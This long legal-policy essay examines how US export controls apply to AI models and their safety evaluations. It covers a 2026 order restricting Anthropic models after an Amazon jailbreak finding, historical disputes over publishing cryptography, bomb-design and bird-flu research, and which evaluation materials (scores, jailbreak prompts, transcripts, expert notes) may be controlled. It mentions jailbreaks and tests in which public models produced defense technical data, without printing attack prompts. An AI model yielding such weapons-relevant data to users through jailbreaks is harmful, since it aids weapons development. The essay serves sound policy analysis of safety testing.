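A safety finding prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, used prompts to get information about security vulnerabilities from Anthropic's AI. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as a serious jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

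Anthropic, by contrast, described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed as minor. It said that the government had known of those vulnerabilities before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon paper, wrote "It's not a jailbreak" and added that the prompts asked for things that defenders need, in a post quoted in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026).

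Moussouris's opinion deserves some weight because it came from an outside expert who had seen the evidence. But Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the paper, and a prompt that helps a defender find a flaw may also help an attacker. Kessler later testified that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and identified CAISI as the office responsible for such assessments. Without seeing that evaluation or the Amazon paper, outsiders can't tell who was right about how dangerous the models were.

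On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter that partly relaxed the first. Under its terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organizations on an attached list and their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

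The department withdrew the order on June 30. Both models were available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By then, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for the two models. The episode lasted less than three weeks, but Kessler made clear in July that it could happen again, telling the House committee that companies that do not follow the voluntary process in the June 2 order now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal".

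### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, a provision of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The first power doesn't fit well with an order that also covered Canadians. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person in the world on that basis. The second power is broader and less tested.

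Both powers apply only if there is an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case, since they are the technology itself. A foreign employee who can read them has probably received that technology. Ordinary users receive only answers to their prompts, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would not have justified cutting those users off.

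The government has a better argument for controlling a model's outputs. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as attack software, the answer may itself be controlled technology, and the user has plainly received it. The same argument could apply to the transcripts that evaluators keep. But most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing to do with controlled items, and Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the two models as a whole, without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items they would help to make.

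That leaves access, which is what the order restricted. BIS had long held that using software over the internet is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. It gave this advice in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

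The government's best reply is that giving people access to a model amounts to releasing its technology if they can use that access to extract it. They can do this through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. A foreign laboratory that sends a model enough questions can copy some of its abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

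Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can often work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. BIS also explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal something. This seems the stronger argument, because distillation takes deliberate effort and a very large number of queries, and a Canadian who asks Fable to summarize a contract learns nothing about how it works.

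Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, the rule on published information. Harvard Law Review calls this "a plausible out" because Fable was so widely available. The argument has a weakness when applied to the model itself, because Anthropic had given the public access to Fable but had not published its weights or code. Section 734.7 also requires that people be free to pass the information on, but AI companies' terms of service usually forbid using a model's answers to build a competing model.

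The argument does raise a problem for the government, though. If answering a user's questions releases the model's technology to that user, then offering the same service to hundreds of millions of people looks a lot like releasing it to the public. The government would have to explain why only the first is a release. A court may never have to decide the question, because the order has been withdrawn.

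### The models and the report about them

The order restricted who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it did not restrict the Amazon researchers' paper, which had helped cause the order. Anthropic showed a copy to Moussouris, who publicly described its contents the next day. Only the ordinary rules on controlled technology, or a decision by Amazon to keep the paper confidential, could have limited sending it to a foreign colleague.

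Foreign evaluators could therefore still discuss old results, but they could not check them or produce new ones. A researcher in London could not test the jailbreak on the model to see whether it was serious. Anthropic's own foreign staff had no access either, though some of them might have been able to fix the jailbreak, as Rozenshtein observes.

The episode may also make developers more reluctant to disclose what evaluators find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies could keep more models to themselves and talk to the government less about possible vulnerabilities. His prediction is reasonable because a company could now lose its main product for weeks over a finding it considers minor.

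BIS could try to control a report directly by sending the letter to the evaluator. Suppose BIS told a nonprofit that it needed a license to send certain jailbreak transcripts abroad. If the nonprofit was free to publish the transcripts and intended to, it could answer that they were not subject to the EAR and that the letter did not apply to them. But a cautious nonprofit might decide to keep the transcripts confidential while its lawyers studied the letter. Under the note to section 734.8, that decision could itself make the transcripts subject to the EAR, and the letter would then apply.

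## Disputes over published science: cryptography, bomb design and bird flu

A nonprofit that received such a letter and published its transcripts anyway would probably rely on the Constitution as well as the regulations. American officials have tried before to stop or delay the publication of research that nobody had classified, most famously in disputes over cryptography, the hydrogen bomb and bird flu. In all three disputes, the scientists and journalists eventually published, although the cryptography dispute resumed in 2026 and isn't over.

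### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government act that stops people from publishing, such as a court injunction or a requirement to get a license first. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said the chief purpose of the First Amendment's guarantee of a free press is to prevent such restraints. Later decisions added a "heavy presumption" that any prior restraint is unconstitutional. Courts are more willing to let the government punish someone after publication.

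The presumption has exceptions. The justices in *Near* thought the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. But in 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lower courts have often used his phrase as a test.

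Licensing rules have to meet procedural standards too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Court held that a censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify any refusal, and that the court must rule promptly. Export agencies don't have to go to court to justify refusing a license.

The First Amendment protects people less when they have agreed to restrictions. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, notes that the government has more power over authors who worked for it or signed a contract with it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book because he had broken a promise to submit it for review, although the government did not argue that the book contained classified information. The amendment also restrains only the government,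 so an AI company that holds an evaluator to a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't violate it.

### The NSA and the cryptographers, 1977 to 1982

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the work in cryptography. Then university researchers developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA feared that open research would give foreign governments codes it couldn't break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, and expose weaknesses in American codes.

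In 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warned in a letter that the institute and the speakers at its upcoming symposium at Cornell University might be prosecuted under arms export law. Meyer gave only a home address in the letter, but he worked for the NSA. The warning concerned work by Stanford researchers, including Martin Hellman, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

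The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the speakers if there was trouble, and the government took no action. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson report, adds that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work. Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

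The government had firmer legal power over inventions. When the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist there, the Patent Office responded with an order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If Davida disclosed the principles of the device to anyone except federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders in 1978 after a public outcry. Such orders apply only to people who seek a patent, so a scientist who publishes without seeking one can avoid them.

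In 1980 Inman also wrote to the NSF about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption system. The NSA thought that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men contact the agency about funding. The NSF approved Adleman's grant but required him to report any results that might need classification and to withhold them for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

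The Justice Department's lawyers had already concluded that the threat in Meyer's letter was legally weak. In 1978, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* advised that requiring a license to publish cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because the ITAR lacked meaningful safeguards. The opinion did not bind the courts. In 1981, the office reviewed a proposed revision of the ITAR and distinguished between two kinds of speakers. It considered a license requirement presumptively unconstitutional for people who had no connection to any foreign enterprise and merely had reason to believe that foreigners might take the data abroad and use it to make arms. It saw a much weaker free speech claim for a company that teaches a foreign customer to build a missile part.

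### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Inman wanted a system to catch dangerous papers before they were published. At his request, the American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

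In 1981 they proposed a voluntary system in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could also ignore the process. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly usable in real systems, and feared that a voluntary system would prepare the way for a compulsory one.

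Accounts conflict on how well the system worked. Pierce calls it a failure, quoting a 1982 book on the NSA that says researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982, had security concerns about only two, and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. That is a lot of papers for a field that was publishing fewer than 100 a year. Wallerstein's count is better evidence than a general remark about researchers' attitudes, though it doesn't show how many authors did not take part.

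The NSA was still unhappy, because one "blockbuster" paper from an author who didn't take part could do more damage than reviewing dozens of ordinary papers had prevented. Wallerstein also doubted that other fields could easily copy the system. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. Few papers would have interfered with the agency's work.

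### Bernstein, Junger and the export of source code

Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper, two C programs, and English instructions that restated the programs almost line by line. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to "export" any of the three. He sued in 1995.

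In 1996 President Clinton moved export control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote similar rules into the EAR. The rules let anyone send a printed book of encryption code abroad without a license but required one for the same code on a floppy disk. Posting the code online where foreigners could reach it counted as an export.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher held for the Ninth Circuit majority that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, so the First Amendment protects it. Officials decided each application by asking whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had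 no deadline. An applicant could appeal inside the department but could not take its final decision to court.

This opinion would have been a powerful precedent, but the government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of judges, and the court agreed and withdrew the opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people post open-source encryption code if they told the government where it was. The court sent the case back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but his suit ended in 2003 when the trial judge ruled that he lacked standing, according to the Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, reported that a government lawyer had told the court that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules.

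Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, brought a similar case in Ohio. He wanted to put an encryption program on the website for his course on computers and the law. The government told him he could print it in a textbook but needed a license to export it electronically, according to AJR's *First Amendment Watch*. The trial judge ruled in 1998 that the First Amendment did not protect the program because its purpose was to perform a task, not to communicate ideas. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* and held that the amendment does protect source code. The judges did not decide whether the license requirement was unlawful, because the rules had changed by then. They also accepted that a court could weigh what the code does against its value as speech.

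*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post, accuses the government of loosening its rules whenever a court was about to strike them down. The timing in both cases fits that accusation. The researchers got most of what they wanted, but never a final ruling that the government may not require a license to publish scientific software. Junger's case remains useful to AI researchers who publish code, because the court did not withdraw its decision. It is less useful for a working attack program, because a court would consider what the program does.

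### The request to stop code-breaking research, 2026

AI has made the NSA's old worry about a blockbuster result much more urgent. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two attacks that researchers had found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. The first attack seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The second worked on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in real use.

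Later findings were more serious. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, which on December 2 urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that these findings do not affect. The companies said the danger was not immediate. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

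By then the press was reporting that the government wanted this research to stop. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's pause began in October. VandeHei (2026) also reported the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement, which did not announce a pause, defended testing models for these abilities before release and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

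The NSA is also considering stricter rules. According to the Reuters story, people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might get a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The legal basis is not obvious. The government can't classify a company's independent findings under the ordinary secrecy order, and no law makes cryptography secret from the start, as one does for nuclear weapons data. The government could write secrecy into contracts with the companies. It could also use export controls, since the methods the companies are withholding probably no longer qualify for the fundamental research exclusion.

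Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the government's role and called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue." The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of Reuters' sources said that classification might bar some non-American cryptographers from reading their own work.

### The hydrogen bomb article

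In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from encyclopedias, other unclassified writing, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. An editor sent part of the draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department decided it contained Restricted Data and asked the magazine to leave out the technical details, but the magazine refused.

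The government then went to court under the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the attorney general seek an injunction against disclosures that would violate it. On March 26, 1979, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the restricted parts. Warren believed the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes enormous resources. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, in which the documents were historical and no statute authorized such an injunction. He also thought that wrongly refusing the injunction, which could contribute to nuclear war, was a graver risk than violating a precious right by wrongly granting it.

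Morland's supporters tried to prove that the secret was already public. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had put them after declassifying them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, because an injunction against one magazine could no longer keep the information secret. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

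This is the only one of these disputes in which an American court ordered someone not to publish, and the order kept the article out of print for about six months. It is a fairly weak precedent, because the appeals court dismissed the case without ruling on the constitutional question, so only one trial judge has approved an injunction of this kind. The case also depended on a statute that covers only nuclear information. But the government could seek a similar injunction against publishing an AI transcript about nuclear weapons, and a judge might well rule as Warren did.

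The lawsuit may even have helped the secret spread. By suing, the government signaled to physicists and hobbyists that Morland was close to the truth, which gave them a reason to look for the same answer.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to know whether it could become contagious among mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC, a Rotterdam university hospital, altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

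The NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the authors publish their general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to order this, and the government did not classify the work, but the journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them. In January, flu researchers began a voluntary pause in such experiments.

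Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could soon set up a workable system for restricted sharing of the details, and they favored publishing the papers in full after a delay. American export law would also have made restricted sharing harder, because Kawaoka's university might have needed licenses to send the withheld methods to flu laboratories in some of the countries where H5N1 was spreading.

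The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board now gave more weight to the benefit for health officials, who could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. Board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce a favorable vote. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

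Fouchier's laboratory was at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government told him that he needed an export license under the EU's dual-use rules to send his revised manuscript to *Science* in Washington. Fouchier argued that the work was exempt as basic scientific research, but he applied under protest in April 2012 and received the license within days. Erasmus MC then challenged the requirement in court.

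The district court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. It decided that making a virus spread through the air was a practical aim, so the research did not qualify for the exemption for basic research. It also rejected the exemption for public information, because Fouchier's team had combined known methods into something new. The judges read both exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a license.

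The ruling is therefore not binding, but no higher court has settled the question it raised for European scientists. Kawaoka did not face this problem, because the EAR don't require a license to send such a draft to a foreign journal.

### What the disputes have in common, and where they conflict

Officials mostly got what they wanted by asking. The cryptographers who sent in their papers and the journals that held back the bird flu studies cooperated without a court order, and the AI companies reportedly did too. A cryptographer in 1981 could read the NSA's reasons, appeal to a committee and still publish. An AI company that pauses research in 2026 consents less freely, because it has no known way to appeal and depends on the government's goodwill for much else.

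Delaying publication helps most when someone can use the time to fix the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to safer cryptography by the first half of 2027. Once most others have done the same, publishing the weaknesses should do much less harm. The delay let Fouchier write a clearer paper but did not make the virus less dangerous. Another six months would not have made Morland's article safer.

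Independent discovery limits how long secrecy can last. Two teams made contagious bird flu at about the same time, two AI companies separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography, and Hansen wrote up the bomb design while Morland's article was under injunction. If two groups can reach a result within months of each other, a third probably can too. This is a stronger reason to reject permanent secrecy than to reject a short delay, because even a few months' head start may help the people who must repair a system.

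The court rulings are harder to reconcile. Warren let the government stop a private citizen's article compiled from public sources, while the Ninth Circuit would not let officials require a license for a mathematician's code. The best explanation is that Warren had a particular article, evidence of its dangers and a statute that allowed the injunction, whereas Bernstein challenged a general licensing system that gave officials wide discretion and the courts no role. An American evaluator who has signed no restriction and wants to publish non-nuclear findings therefore has a strong constitutional position. To stop publication, the government would probably have to persuade a judge, before anyone posted a copy, that the particular document would cause grave and immediate harm.

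## Which parts of an AI safety evaluation could be export-controlled

An evaluator applying the export rules has to consider the particular document, as a judge deciding whether to stop a publication would. Evaluators can share most of their results with foreigners, even if they never publish them, because the results would not help anyone make a controlled item. They may need a license to share some transcripts and notes.

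This matters most when a developer keeps its evaluation confidential. Neither the publication rule nor the fundamental research exclusion is then likely to apply, so the outcome depends on whether the information is technology and, if so, whether the control list describes it.

### What makes information "technology"

Information that is not necessary for making, using or maintaining an item is not "technology", and a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on scope puts it outside the EAR. An evaluator who has only this kind of information can stop at the first of the two steps.

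Technology for a listed item is usually controlled only if it is "required". *Part 772*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's glossary of the EAR, defines "required" technology as technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for whatever puts the item on the list. In its example, a product needs a license if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Three techniques can produce a version that reaches 399 MHz and two more bring it up to 400, so only those two are "required".

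The same reasoning applies to biology. Knowing how to keep a cell culture sterile helps someone grow a dangerous virus, but it helps just as much with a harmless one. A step that matters only for producing a listed virus is a much better candidate for control.

### Scores, methods and test questions

A headline score is very unlikely to be controlled. If a model answers 71 percent of a test's virology questions correctly, the figure describes the model and does not help a reader grow a virus. An attacker could use it to choose a model, but the definition does not cover that kind of help. The result is the same under the ITAR. Berkeley Lab's *Technical Data Technology* notes that even general system descriptions of defense articles are not technical data, and a score usually contains less information than such a description.

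A detailed breakdown of scores could be technology for an AI model, because it might help engineers improve the model and the EAR definition of development includes testing prototypes. It would probably be EAR99, though, because the control list entry for AI models covers their weights and not reports on how they behave.

A result could be export-controlled if it identifies a method that works. Suppose a model proposes five ways to make a listed virus easier to produce, and laboratory tests show that one succeeds. A report that describes the successful method, rather than only giving the score of one out of five, contains a finding about how to produce the virus.

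Test methods are usually safe to share. The number of times testers asked each question, the tools they gave the model and the scores of a human comparison group are facts about measurement. The exception is a method that includes real laboratory work on a dangerous organism. Testers who use harmless organisms as proxies mostly avoid this problem.

Question sets need closer reading because the grading key may set out each step of a correct answer even when the question reveals very little. If experts compiled the key from published papers, its contents may already be public. If they drew on unpublished experience with a listed pathogen, the key could be controlled technology even before anyone gives the test to a model. The evaluators could still show foreign colleagues the questions and withhold the key.

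### Prompts that defeat safeguards

A jailbreak prompt is at most information about operating the model. Under older guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, information counts as "use" technology for a deemed export only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and a prompt covers only operation. The current definition of technology lists operation separately, so a prompt might still qualify as technology of some kind. But the prompt would be EAR99 unless an entry on the control list covers information about operating that kind of item.

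Some testers give a model half of a dangerous method and ask it to supply the rest. The prompt itself may contain controlled technology, whether or not the model answers.

### Transcripts, expert notes and advice on fixes

Most transcripts contain nothing controlled, since many end in a refusal and others contain textbook science or mistakes. But a transcript with a working, unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen closely fits the definition of technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content, so it doesn't matter that a machine wrote the transcript.

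A model's fluent but wrong answer is probably not controlled, because nobody needs false instructions to produce anything. But it is often hard to tell whether the method in an answer works, and the evaluator may be unable to check without doing the dangerous experiment. A cautious evaluator would therefore treat a plausible method as if it worked.

Expert comments can be more sensitive than the transcripts they discuss. An expert who notes that the fourth step would fail, and explains how to correct it, may turn a useless answer into a working method. Even "this would work" can help a reader choose among several answers. By contrast, a comment that the model performed as well as a good graduate student should not raise export-control concerns.

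Advice on fixes is usually harmless too, because telling a developer to retrain its model, block a topic or monitor certain accounts does not help anyone make a weapon. However, engineers who build a filter need examples of the answers it should catch, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that work on safeguards can also involve transferring controlled information.

Evaluators can often solve these problems by editing. If two pages of a 60-page report contain controlled technology, they can remove those pages and share the rest, as long as a reader couldn't reconstruct the missing pages from what remains.

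### Biological evaluations

Bloomfield and colleagues describe three ordinary exchanges inside the United States that could each be an export:

- A Canadian researcher at an AI company writes prompts to get a model to explain how to make ricin, a toxin.
- An American contractor gives a developer's British employee a test protocol that reveals how to weaponize anthrax.
- An academic from the European Union, working at an American university, analyzes a report on a model's dangerous abilities.

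A single evaluation might therefore need several authorizations from two agencies. But these exchanges are exports only if they transfer controlled information. The Canadian can write a question about ricin without receiving any technology, but the model's answer could release some. Having asked for the answer may not exempt the Canadian, because the EAR also require authorization for an act that releases technology "to yourself or another person".

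The EAR now allow most biological information to be shared with citizens of Australia Group countries without a license. Until December 2023, sharing production technology for listed pathogens and toxins required a license even for those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed most of that requirement. In 2021, the bureau had approved about 1,000 applications to send such items and technology to members and denied none. The group includes India, Mexico and Ukraine as well as most Western allies, but not China, Israel or Singapore.

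Two toxins, which the Federal Register's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) identifies as ricin and saxitoxin, remain under the stricter rule because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* requires a license to share technology for producing them with any country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. Sharing an unpublished production method for ricin with the Canadian researcher would therefore require a license, even though Canada belongs to the Australia Group.

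The anthrax protocol is a harder case because it may fall under the ITAR, which have no Australia Group exception. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreigner about how a model could help weaponize anthrax could require State Department authorization. A company can't always predict which rules an answer will fall under, because a tester may ask about an ordinary pathogen and receive an answer about a military version.

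A license often takes a month or more to get, so a company must delay its product, limit the testing to Americans or risk breaking the law. Work with foreign governments is sometimes easier, because an EAR license exception called GOV covers some transfers to foreign agencies that cooperate with the United States or an allied government on biodefense or counterproliferation. The exception might cover some projects with the UK AI Security Institute, but it does not cover commercial use.

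Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the rules. If a company may be liable when its model gives controlled information to foreign customers, it has a good reason to find out beforehand what the model can produce.

### The limits on US persons

The EAR restrict some conduct even when nobody exports anything. Without authorization, US persons may not provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether an American tester breaks this rule by getting a model to describe steps toward a weapon. They think this should not count as a violation, but worry that the uncertainty could discourage testing unless the Commerce Department confirms it.

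For this purpose, the glossary's definition of a US person includes any person in the United States, so a British or Chinese tester in San Francisco has the same duty as an American colleague.

CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* explains that the EAR's "catch-all" controls on weapons assistance apply to any type of American commodity, software or technology. The risk to honest testers seems small, because the controls apply only if their work assists or benefits the making of a weapon and they know that it may. The EAR definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, but a tester at an AI company normally has no reason to think that anyone will build a weapon from the results. Someone who did have a reason could not rely on the material being EAR99.

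### Tests of models from four developers

The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested whether public AI models would produce information covered by the ITAR, and Just Security published the results. The testers worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items the ITAR cover. They asked models from four leading American developers only straightforward questions about several categories of defense articles, with no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

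This is useful evidence that the problem is real, but it doesn't show how common it is. The published account omits the number of questions and the success rate, and "at least one category" could mean only one. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate. They also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get around the ITAR, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

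A determined user would try jailbreaks and would probably get more controlled material than ordinary prompts would produce. Safety evaluators also use jailbreaks, often on models with fewer safeguards, so they are more likely than ordinary customers to end up with such material.

### Whether a model's answers are "published"

The institute gives three reasons why a model's answers may not be public information, even though AI companies train their models largely on public text.

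One argument for controlling a model's output is that the model can combine scattered facts into something new. This argument is persuasive when no public source contains the resulting method. The Dutch court in the bird flu case reasoned in much the same way about Fouchier's combination of known methods. But a model that paraphrases a published protocol has produced nothing the EAR control, because rewording adds no new information. The difficulty for evaluators is proving that a method is already public, so a tester who can find it in an open journal should save the citation with the transcript.

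The institute also points out that not all training data meet the legal tests for public information. This matters much more under the ITAR, which have an outdated list of publication routes, than under the EAR, where posting on any open website is enough. Even under the ITAR, the test is whether the information is in the public domain, regardless of which copy the developer used for training. A fact that a model learned from an obscure website should therefore qualify if it also appears in a library book.

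The remaining reason is that a model writes each answer for one user, so giving the answer does not make it public. This is less convincing for a model that gives anyone the same answer on request, just as a library book is available to the public even if only one person has ever borrowed it. However, restrictive terms of service could defeat the argument that such answers are public, as they might have for Fable.

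The institute's argument is stronger for safety evaluations than for ordinary chats. Evaluators often test unreleased models, or versions with some safeguards switched off, and the public can't get those answers by asking. A transcript of such a test does not count as published merely because a similar model is on sale. If the transcript is subject only to the EAR, the evaluator can remove it from control by publishing it, though publishing a working method for making a pathogen would be reckless.

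### Deemed exports inside AI companies

A developer may be responsible when its model gives controlled information to a foreigner. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of an item. Just Security argues that this is the developer when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The developer might face a civil penalty even if a user tricked the model.

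This seems the most practical reading, but it still leaves outside evaluators responsible for their own exports. A contractor who saves a controlled transcript and emails it to a colleague in Singapore has made a separate export.

The problem also arises among the developer's staff, who often use powerful models before the company has added safeguards. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) warns that a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it. The article cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. That figure overstates how many people the deemed-export rule affects, because it includes citizens and green-card holders, whom the rule does not cover.

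Defense and semiconductor companies manage this risk with a technology control plan, a written set of rules on which employees may see controlled technology and under what conditions. It usually covers physical and computer security, staff screening, training and regular checks. An AI company has to adapt the plan, because controlled information may not exist in any file until an employee prompts a model for it. Just Security therefore recommends recording employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

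The article also recommends matching the screening to the job, with only basic checks for most employees and a closer look at the foreign contacts of people who run weapons-related tests. But a Chinese citizen who passes every check still needs a license to receive controlled technology unless an exception applies.

### Cyber evaluations

For cyber evaluations, the main EAR controls concern "intrusion software", which the EAR glossary defines as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or change data, or make a program run externally supplied instructions. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

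The control list covers technology for developing intrusion software and tools specially designed or modified to generate, direct or deliver it, but does not directly control the intrusion software itself. The bureau proposed an earlier version of these controls in 2015, but security researchers objected that it would stop them from warning foreign companies about flaws. The version the bureau adopted in 2021 excludes vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology.

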